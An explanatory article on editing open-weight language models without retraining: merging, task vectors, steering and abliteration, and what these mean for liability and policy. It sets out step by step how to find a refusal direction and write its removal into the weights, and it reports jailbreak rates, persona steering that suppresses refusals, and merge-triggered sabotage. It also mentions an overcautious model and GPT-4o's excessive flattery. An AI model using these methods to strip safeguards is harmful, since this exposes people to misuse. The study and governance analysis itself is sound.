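# Cheap edits to released AI models and what they mean for provenance, liability, evaluation and open-weight policy

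## Open weights, safety training and editing without retraining

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, so that anyone can download, run and change them. Alibaba, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and the Chinese company Z.ai have all released open-weight language models. Developers normally train these models to refuse harmful requests before publishing them, but anyone who has the weights can alter that behaviour, sometimes without further training. They can average the weights with those of another model, push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs, or remove from the weights whatever produces the refusals. A change that alters a released model's behaviour without further training is called a cheap edit. Cheap edits matter for governance because the developer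 tests and documents the model it released, which may differ from the one people later run.

### Weights and activations

A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each word or part of a word that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets them, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes again for every input.

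Suppose one unit of a model has two weights, 0.8 and −0.3. If it receives 2 and 1 from the previous layer, its activation is 0.8 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.3. If it receives 0 and 1, its activation is −0.3. The activation changes with the input while the weights stay the same. Real models are far larger. The programmer Simon Willison gives the size of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, as 753 billion weights in 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight.

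No entry in a weights file stands for French, chemistry or declining to answer, so anyone who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone has to find out where it sits. The model's activations help with this. At any given layer, they form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. If the points for one kind of prompt lie consistently to one side of the points for another kind, the line from the first group to the second is a direction that an editor can strengthen or remove.

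### How a model comes to refuse

The main training run teaches a model to predict text, including harmful text. Refusals come mostly from the safety training that follows. *WRDO* (2026), a paper on refusal directions, says this training usually combines supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning, in which the model learns from sample answers, with preference optimisation, which shifts it towards the answers judges preferred. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe two common techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs and the model learns from the ratings. In adversarial training, developers write attacks that draw out harmful behaviour and then train the model to refuse them.

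Safety training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, and it usually doesn't delete the dangerous knowledge. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which preference optimisation left a model's capacity for toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. This suggests that anyone who could locate refusal in a model could remove it with little effect on the model's other abilities.

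Arditi and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, at least to a first approximation. They compared a model's average activations on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones. Across 13 chat models, adding the difference made the model refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal. An edited Llama 3 model no longer refused a harmful request but still recited a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the edit did more than block a few stock phrases. Removing this direction is now called abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration". Whether a single direction fully explains refusal is still disputed.

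### Downloading a model and using one through an interface

Most people use a language model without having its weights. They reach it through a website or an interface for programs (an API), and the model runs on the developer's servers. The company can filter inputs and outputs, watch for misuse, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also reverse an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025 and then returned to an earlier version after outside testers found it excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. A company can stop distributing a file, but it has no reliable way to disable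 copies that people have already downloaded.

Z.ai runs GLM-5.2 as a service and also publishes its weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that the safeguards around the service don't protect a copy that someone runs on their own hardware. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on controlling access. After release, the developer is left with measures such as refusal training, which people with the weights can often undo easily. The report also describes the benefits of open weights to users, who can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and build on it knowing that no provider will alter or withdraw it.

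A model's refusals can fail even if nobody has edited them out. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, it occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after being asked a few more times. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models in competition with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's. With models as lightly guarded as these, an edit mainly saves the user from having to coax the model.

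### What makes an edit cheap

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples. The software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which way to adjust each trainable weight to reduce the gap, adjusts them all slightly and repeats the process. A cheap edit skips this loop. According to Young, abliteration needs a few hundred contrasting prompts and a single graphics processor (GPU). It changes only a few of the model's weight matrices, the large tables that hold its weights.

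Editing without retraining differs from fine-tuning in method, but it is not always cheaper. Fine-tuning can be a small job too. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove harmful knowledge permanently. Editing without training also still takes computation. Heretic, an open-source program that automates abliteration, tries many versions of an edit and scores each one; Young allowed it 100 trials per search. Its newer default method, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation, is closer still to training because it uses optimisation to fit a correction to each matrix it targets, so that the matrix handles harmful prompts much as it handles harmless ones. Young counts it as free of fine-tuning because nothing trains the whole model end to end. That distinction seems fair, but it is a judgement, and it could matter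 wherever a legal rule counts the computing power used for training.

Some cheap edits are also "inference-free", which means they add no computation to inference, the running of a finished model. *WRDO* describes abliteration in this sense, as a one-time change to the weights with no overhead at inference. The edited file holds as many weights as the original, in the same arrangement, so the computer performs the same multiplications for each word, only with some different numbers. Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models into one, has the same property. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, contrast it with an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their answers. An ensemble of three equal-sized models takes about three times as much computation to run as a single model merged from them.

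Editing without retraining may or may not involve running the model to make the edit. Simple merging does not, because a program can average the corresponding numbers in two model files and write the results to a third without either model processing a prompt. Careful editors will still test the result, and some newer merging methods use activations, which requires running the models. Abliteration also requires some runs, because the editor has to measure activations to find the direction to remove.

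A steering vector is a direction that software adds to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. The software normally adds it every time the model runs, which takes a little extra computation each time. If someone loads the same weights in a program that doesn't add the vector, the original behaviour returns.

The table compares these edits, with a separate row for interpolation, the simplest form of merging. Interpolation takes a weighted average of two models with the same architecture (the same layout of layers and matrices).

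| Edit | What it needs | Does it change the weights file? | What a later inspector could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Two models with the same architecture, ideally fine-tuned from a common ancestor, and a mixing proportion; no run of either model | Yes, wherever the two models differ | A file that matches neither parent; with both parents to hand, weights that lie on a straight line between theirs |
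| Merging (other rules) | Two or more related models and a rule for combining them; usually no run | Yes, to an extent that depends on the rule | A file of ordinary size and layout; comparison with the right parents may show what came from each |
| Steering | A vector, usually measured on contrasting prompts, and software that adds it during every run | Normally no | Nothing in the weights, which match the original exactly; the vector sits in the software or in a separate file |
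| Abliteration | A few hundred contrasting prompts and hardware that can run the model | Yes, in a few matrices | With the original to hand, a small and regular difference in those matrices; without it, little beyond a model that seldom refuses |

Much in the last column depends on having the original model for comparison. An inspector who has it can subtract one file from the other, and the difference left by abliteration has a simple structure. One measure of this is rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe the change to a matrix. In matrices with thousands of rows, Young reports a rank between one and six for the methods that remove directions and 50 for Arbitrary-Rank Ablation. An inspector without the original has to rely mostly on what the uploader says.

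Uploaders often disclose that they have removed a model's safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. The tags are voluntary, so the count misses untagged edited models. It also doesn't separate edits made without retraining from fine-tuning, or show how many people use the models.

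### Why people edit models

Many edits have nothing to do with refusals. Someone who has one model fine-tuned for medical questions and another for Japanese may want a single model that handles both, and merging them avoids the expense of training a third or running the two side by side. Song and Zheng note that merged models have reached the top ranks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of open models. Researchers also edit models to learn how they work, as in the discovery of the refusal direction, and AISI lists safety research among the work that requires access to weights. A careful developer also has reason to attack its own model before release. Casper and colleagues call for tampering tests, in which the tester modifies the model and then measures what it can do.

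Models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) gives the example of an overcautious model that, when asked how to cut the head off a fish, responds with a warning about the health of the fish. The paper's method finds a direction for false refusals, subtracts what that direction shares with the one for genuine refusals, and removes only the remainder from the model. An adjustable coefficient sets how much of the shared part to subtract, and so how readily the model answers borderline requests.

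Security work has the same problem, with higher stakes, because a request to find the holes in a system reads much the same whether it comes from the owner or an attacker. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, flagged a request for a security scan. It also describes how Hugging Face, after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models failed to help with its defence. Both examples are about choosing an open model rather than editing one, but a security tester whose open model refuses has the same motive to edit it.

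Political censorship is another reason to remove refusals. A developer can train a model to avoid questions about its government just as it can train it to avoid questions about explosives, and a reader who deplores removing the refusals about explosives may welcome removing those about the government. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, calls safety training in general "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that his tool "turns a model into an answering machine". That is a fair description of blunt abliteration, but such a model helps extortionists as well as historians, and the edited weights don't show which use the editor intended.

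Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, in several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm. Any copy at the end of such a chain raises four questions for governance. Which model is it, and which released models does it descend from? Who is accountable for it if the developer, editor, host and user are all different people? Do the tests that the developer ran before release still apply to it? And should the developer have released the weights, knowing that others could change them so easily?

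## How interpolation and merging change a model

Interpolation and other kinds of merging are arithmetic on weights files. To interpolate between model A and model B, a program computes, for each pair of corresponding weights,

(1 − a) × A + a × B

The editor chooses a, the proportion of model B in the mix. At a = 0 the result is model A, at a = 1 it is model B, and at a = 0.5 it is the average of their weights. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) point out in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that interpolation doesn't need a GPU.

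### Task vectors

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it started from. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that adding, scaling and subtracting task vectors can change a model's behaviour.

A model with two weights, starting at (1.0, 2.0), is enough to show how this works. One developer fine-tunes it on medical questions and gets variant A, (1.4, 2.0). Another fine-tunes it on Japanese and gets variant B, (1.0, 1.6). A's task vector is (0.4, 0) and B's is (0, −0.4). The average of the two variants is (1.2, 1.8), which has half of each change. Adding both task vectors to the starting model gives (1.4, 1.6), which has each change in full. Multiplying each task vector by 0.5 before adding it gives the same result as averaging the variants.

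In general, the editor adds λ times the sum of the task vectors to the starting weights, and picks λ by testing a few values. The example is an easy case because A changed only the first weight and B only the second, while real fine-tunes often change the same weights. Still, Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks are usually close to orthogonal (at right angles, as A's and B's are here), which probably helps. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, on eight tasks. Adding two task vectors at a time kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the models fine-tuned for each task, and adding all eight kept 91.2%.

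Subtracting A's task vector from the starting model gives (0.6, 2.0), which moves the model away from what A learned. The interpolation formula from the starting model to A gives the same result with a = −1. This is extrapolation, because the result lies outside the line segment between the two models. Setting a = 2 extrapolates in the other direction and doubles A's change, giving (1.8, 2.0).

Subtracting a task vector can remove unwanted behavior from a model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on very toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which cut its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning the model on civil comments reduced the toxic share only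 to 1.8%, and a random vector of the same size had no effect. Song and Zheng also describe subtraction as a way to remove toxic language or stereotyping without harming a model's core command of language.

Extrapolating too far badly damages a model, however, so an editor can't get a more obedient or more capable model just by increasing a. Hu and colleagues exaggerated the change from a base model (one with only the main training run) to its instruction-tuned version. Raising a from 1.1 to 2.0 reduced the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 75.4% to 10.3%, and accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%.

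A person can do this arithmetic without having trained any of the models. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face and tried adding their task vectors to their own fine-tuned text classifiers. The best additions raised average accuracy slightly, from 78.1% to 78.6%. Hu and colleagues describe a 2025 method that takes the task vector from a base model's instruction tuning and adds it to a newer version of that base model, so the newer version gets the older one's instruction tuning without going through it.

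### Why the models need a common ancestor

Averaging two weights is only useful if both do the same job. In unrelated models they usually don't, because the units in a layer have no fixed order (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022, *Git Re-Basin*). Swapping two units and rearranging the next layer's weights to match doesn't change what the network computes.

Suppose a network's first unit has weights (1, 0) and responds to the first input, while its second unit has weights (0, 1) and responds to the second input. Another network, trained separately, may learn the same two units in the opposite order. Averaging the networks position by position produces two identical units with weights (0.5, 0.5), so the merged network can no longer distinguish between its two inputs. ResNet50, a common image network, has about 10^55109 equivalent orderings of its units, so two separate training runs are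 very unlikely to produce the same one.

Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it starts with the units already in place and moves the weights comparatively little. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, measured the performance of image networks at points along the straight line between two trained models. Performance did not drop between two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but it dropped clearly between two models trained from scratch, even when both had started from the same random weights. On clip-art images, the distance between the weights of two fine-tuned models was 178, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. Researchers call a region of weights that perform well a basin, and the rise in error between two basins a barrier.

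Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, put this to practical use. Developers commonly fine-tune a model many times with different settings, keep the best version and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged 72 fine-tunes of CLIP. The best single fine-tune scored 80.38% on ImageNet, a standard image test, and the average of all 72 scored slightly less, 79.97%. A "greedy soup", which starts with the best model and adds another only if accuracy on held-out images doesn't fall, scored 81.03%. The greedy rule also excludes any fine-tune that ended up in another basin.

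Common ancestry is neither strictly necessary for a good merge nor always sufficient. Ainsworth and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match another's, usually within minutes. It removed the barrier between two image networks trained separately on a small dataset, but a barrier remained on ImageNet. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making networks wider improves their merges even without reordering. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that language models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate basins. People who merge language models mostly choose models with a common ancestor. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) and *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (Jang, Kim and colleagues,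 2026) propose ways to make even these models merge badly.

### When the changes conflict

Suppose three fine-tunes change the same weight by +0.30, −0.20 and +0.01. The average change is about +0.04, so the merged model has lost most of what the first two learned there. Several merging rules try to do better. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) explain two of the most popular in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*

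TIES first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are noise. In the example, this removes the +0.01. TIES then adds the remaining changes, +0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10, and takes the sign of the total, which is positive here. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign. This drops the −0.20 and leaves +0.30, which TIES multiplies by λ and adds to the starting weight.

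DARE sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.8, a change of 0.10 has an 80% chance of becoming 0 and a 20% chance of becoming 0.50, so its expected value is still 0.10. The resulting task vectors overlap less, and the editor then combines them by simple addition or, more often, by TIES (together called DARE-TIES).

The choice of merging rule seems to matter less as models grow. Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments on Google PaLM-2 models with 1 billion to 64 billion weights, combining up to eight specialist models. At the larger sizes, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES gave very similar results. Merges of eight large specialists often did better on unfamiliar tasks than a single model trained on all eight tasks.

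Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, went up to 72 billion weights and made 10,866 merges, most of them from specialists in mathematics, science and coding. They found that the average prediction error of a merge of k specialists follows a simple formula:

error = floor + A / (k + b)

The floor falls as the model gets larger, A sets how much merging more specialists can help, and b is a small correction. Intuitively, the 1/k shape arises because averaging k task vectors cancels out their differences, as averaging k measurements cancels out noise. Merging five of nine available specialists gave about 85% of the possible improvement, and merging six gave 90%. At 32 billion weights, the merging rules differed by no more than about 2% once eight specialists were merged.

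Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to merge, but part of their measure of ease is how few errors the merged model makes, and larger models would be expected to make fewer errors anyway. Yadav and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fairer test, scoring each merged model relative to the specialist models that went into it. Neither group measured refusals, and the largest models they merged were less than a tenth the size of GLM-5.2.

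### What well-meant merges do to safety

The best-known warning about merging is *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024). According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), it showed that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. For example, someone combining a medical model with a coding model may unknowingly choose a medical model that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the merged model may stop refusing them too.

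When all the parent models refuse harmful requests, the merged model may refuse them too. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) took five task-specific fine-tunes of Llama 2, merged them in all ten possible pairs, and tested the merges with plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. At both 7 billion and 13 billion weights, the average success rate of these requests was 0.0%. This is only partly reassuring, because undisguised requests are about the easiest test of a safeguard.

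Choudhary and colleagues ran a harder test on a much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B. They fine-tuned one copy to refuse jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and another to grade how harmful a medical prompt is on a four-point scale. The first copy refused 88.0% of jailbreaks, while the second refused only 0.8%, presumably because it had learned to grade prompts rather than decline them. The researchers then merged the two in equal parts, using four different merging rules. The merged models still refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, but their accuracy at grading harm was at most 12.9%, down from 77.0% for the grading model and worse than guessing.

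Refusal dominated the merges because the refuser's task vector was four to five times larger than the grader's in every layer. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000. When the researchers cut the refuser's data to 9,000 examples as well, it still refused 77.0% of jailbreaks on its own, but its merges refused 29.2% under DARE-TIES, 58.8% under plain averaging and 69.2% under TIES. The choice of merging rule therefore matters a great deal at this dataset size. The result also suggests a limit to Hammoud and colleagues' warning, because whether one model makes a merge unsafe probably depends on how far its training moved the weights compared with the other models' training. If so, light safety training would be at particular risk in a merge with a heavily fine-tuned model that doesn't refuse.

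Merging an instruction-tuned model with its own base version can also make it less safe. Hu and colleagues tried this merge because instruction tuning makes models overconfident. Moving part of the way back to the base model makes their stated confidence more accurate and can also improve their answers. The table gives some of the results for Gemma-3-12B, where a is the share of the instruction-tuned model in the merge. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. ToxiGen tests for hateful text, and higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, and lower scores are safer.

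| a | MMLU-Pro (%) | IFEval (%) | ToxiGen | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 39.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back to its base model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points and its instruction-following score by less than one point. Over the same step, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1 on ToxiGen, slightly below its base model. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed at any mixture, which fits the view that safety training leaves such knowledge in place. The ToxiGen results are strange because scores drop sharply near the tuned model, then barely change from the halfway mixture to the base model. ToxiGen also doesn't test whether models refuse dangerous requests, so somebody should repeat the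 sweep with a test that does before anyone relies on these results.

### Deliberate removal

Such merges can add risk even when the base model is already public, because a base model is hard to use. Gemma's base model scored 19.4% on following instructions, while the merge at a = 0.9 scored 76.2% and had lost most of the ToxiGen gain. A person who wants a capable assistant without safeguards would get more from that merge than from the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that merges add no new risk, because the base model is public and any mixture is at least as safe, but this comparison ignores how usable each model is. A smaller problem is that their own figures don't quite support the safety claim. At a = 0.7, the Qwen merge did about two points worse than the base model on both safety tests, though a gap that small could be noise.

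In principle, someone could aim for that result on purpose by subtracting the task vector of safety training, as Ilharco and colleagues did with toxicity. But that vector is hard to obtain. When developers publish both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, the difference between them usually includes both safety training and instruction tuning, and subtracting all of it gives back the base model. This may be one reason people who want to remove refusals tend to use abliteration, which targets refusals more narrowly.

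Merging also carries a separate risk of sabotage, which the person doing the merging may not notice. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) showed that an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own but become unsafe when merged, so testing each parent separately would miss the problem. In experiments on nine language models and four merging rules, harmful response rates reached 85.4%.

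### Merges that restore safety

The same arithmetic can repair a model. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless, and *SafeMERGE* tries to restore them afterwards. It compares each layer of the fine-tuned model with a direction associated with safe behaviour, then merges any layer that has drifted too far with the matching layer from a safety-aligned model. It leaves the other layers unchanged. The researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, on tasks including school mathematics problems, and report that it preserved safety while keeping the models useful.

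In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues interpolate between two whole-model task vectors, one from a specialist and one from an aligned general-purpose model. An earlier version of the paper, *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors to Achieve Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, applied the method to Llama 3 specialists in medicine and finance and reported large gains in alignment with little or no loss on tests of medical and financial knowledge.

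These repairs require an aligned relative of the damaged model, and someone has to notice the damage. An overall safety score may not reveal it. Song and Zheng warn that a merged model can be safe in some of its abilities and less safe in others. They recommend testing for this directly, and also running attacks designed to find weaknesses that the merge introduced.

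## How steering vectors and abliteration change a model

Steering and abliteration each target one behaviour, whereas merging blends everything two models have learned. Steering and abliteration both start from a direction in the model's activations associated with that behaviour. Steering adds some of that direction while the model runs, and abliteration removes it permanently.

### Finding a direction

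To find a direction, an editor usually runs the model on two kinds of prompt, records the activations at the same point in each run, averages the activations for each kind, and subtracts one average from the other. Prompts of the same kind also differ in topic, length and wording, but these differences tend to cancel out over many prompts.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two harmful prompts produce the activations (3.5, 5) and (4.5, 5), and two harmless prompts produce (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference between them is (3, 4), which has length 5 because 3² + 4² = 5². Dividing by 5 gives r = (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way and has length 1.

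The dot product, r · h, measures how much of r an activation h contains. It multiplies the corresponding numbers in r and h and adds the results. For h = (2, 1), it is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. It is 6.4 for the harmful average and 1.4 for the harmless average.

### Adding and removing it

Steering uses the formula

h′ = h + a v

where v is the steering vector and a sets the strength. A negative a pushes the model the other way. With v = r and a = 2, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.2, 2.6), and its dot product with r rises from 2 to 4. The software adds the same amount whatever the prompt.

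Removal subtracts however much of r each activation happens to contain:

h′ = h − r (r · h)

For h = (2, 1), this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of the result with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so no component along r remains. The formula works only if r has length one, since a longer r would make it subtract too much.

The table compares removal with steering by a fixed amount, a = −2.

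| Activation | r · h | After subtracting 2r | r · h′ after subtracting | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5), the harmful average | 6.4 | (2.8, 3.4) | 4.4 | (0.16, −0.12) |
| (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (1, 1), the harmless average | 1.4 | (−0.2, −0.6) | −0.6 | (0.16, −0.12) |

Subtracting a fixed amount leaves the two averages as far apart as before. Removing the direction moves them to the same point, so later layers can no longer use the difference between them. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and removing one direction leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unchanged, at least at the point of the edit.

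### Writing the removal into the weights

Removal in this form needs software that intervenes every time the model runs. Abliteration gets the same result by changing the weights. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total of activations, called the residual stream. If a weight matrix W writes to the stream, it turns its input x into W x. Taking r out of that output gives

W x − r (rᵀ W x) = (W − r rᵀ W) x

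Here rᵀ is r written as a row, so rᵀ W x is just the dot product of r and W x. The right-hand side is an ordinary matrix multiplied by x. The editor can therefore calculate that matrix once and save it in place of the old one:

W′ = W − r rᵀ W

Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). The input x = (1, 0) gives W x = (2, 1), the activation from the earlier example. The product rᵀ W is (2, 3), so r rᵀ W has the rows (1.2, 1.8) and (1.6, 2.4). Subtracting these from W gives W′, which has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.6). W′ x is then (0.8, −0.6), as before.

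No input can make W′ produce an output with a component along r. If the editor changes every matrix and constant term that writes to the stream, the edited file behaves exactly as the original would with the direction removed at every step. Changing only a few matrices, as in the abliteration that Young describes, only approximates this, because the others can still add a component along r. The subtracted matrix has rank one, since both of its rows are multiples of (2, 3). An inspector with the original file can look for this rank-one difference.

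### The original experiments

Abliteration goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, they picked one difference between averages and removed it at every layer and every position in the text. They then gave the model 100 harmful requests and scored each response for both refusal and safety. The safety score matters because a damaged model might stop refusing but produce only nonsense.

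The unedited models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Because adding it also produced refusals, Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. They called it a refusal direction because of its effect, but allowed that it might represent something like harm or danger.

The edit did little damage on most standard tests. The exception was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing the average-difference direction lowered the TruthfulQA scores of all seven models they tested, which had up to 14 billion weights, by 3.0 to 8.3 points. Gemma 2 9B's score, for example, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. Some of the test's questions probably touch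 on subjects that safety training has taught models to handle carefully. If so, the edit removes some useful caution along with the refusals.

### One direction or several

Comparing averages can find a direction that works, but it can't show that there is only one. Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to look for others. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. The vectors they found reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average.

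Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal. If two directions at right angles both control refusal, and so does every combination of them with non-negative weights, those combinations form a two-dimensional cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Directions sampled from the higher-dimensional cones controlled refusal less reliably, though this decline was smaller in the larger Qwen models than in the smaller ones.

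A cone of refusal directions might still reflect a single mechanism. Even when two directions are at right angles, removing one early in the model can weaken the other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement that removing either direction must not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this requirement and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together suppressed more refusals, and eventually suppressed more than removing the average-difference direction did. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the search may have missed others because it used the same target answers for every direction.

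Another way to look for separate mechanisms is to compare kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer, and of requests that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions were related but clearly distinct.

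Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, and another produced short expressions of confusion.

Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. Without the general safety direction, the three models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. On a pool of refused requests of all kinds, removing that direction overturned only 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals, while removing one direction estimated from all 11 categories overturned 69.5% to 87.1%. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's other finding that removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, so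 the exact percentages deserve some caution. The pattern does fit what Joad and colleagues found when they broke the activations down into smaller features. Some features were active in every kind of refusal, while many others were specific to one style or subject.

Refusals can also disappear while the refusal direction is still in place. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered two models towards a compliant persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so adding it didn't simply cancel the refusal direction. When they removed the persona direction two layers after adding it, the refusal rate rose to 85.9%. Removing a random direction there instead left the rate at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still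 computes the refusal but doesn't express it. Steering had a weaker effect on Qwen2.5-7B, where the refusal rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Steering can reduce refusals without an equal rise in harmful answers. Only 42.2% of the steered Llama model's responses counted as getting past the safeguard, and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degenerate. Counting only refusals would have greatly overstated how useful the steered model was to an attacker.

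On this evidence, refusal involves more than a single direction, but the original finding that one direction can control it still stands. Someone removing refusals may need to edit only one well-chosen direction, whereas a developer who wants refusals to survive has to guard against several ways of disabling them.

### Recognising harm and refusing

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model must first detect the harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Adding either one to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "No" or "Certainly". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed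 the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

In a discussion under the online version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not refusing, so the refusal direction, which produces "No" here, may only make negative-sounding words more likely. One of the researchers largely agreed, replying that the direction may work at a shallow level by making models more likely to use the words they refuse with. The objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the main result, that a model can refuse a request without classing it as harmful.

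Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduce a model's refusal signal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its representation of harm.

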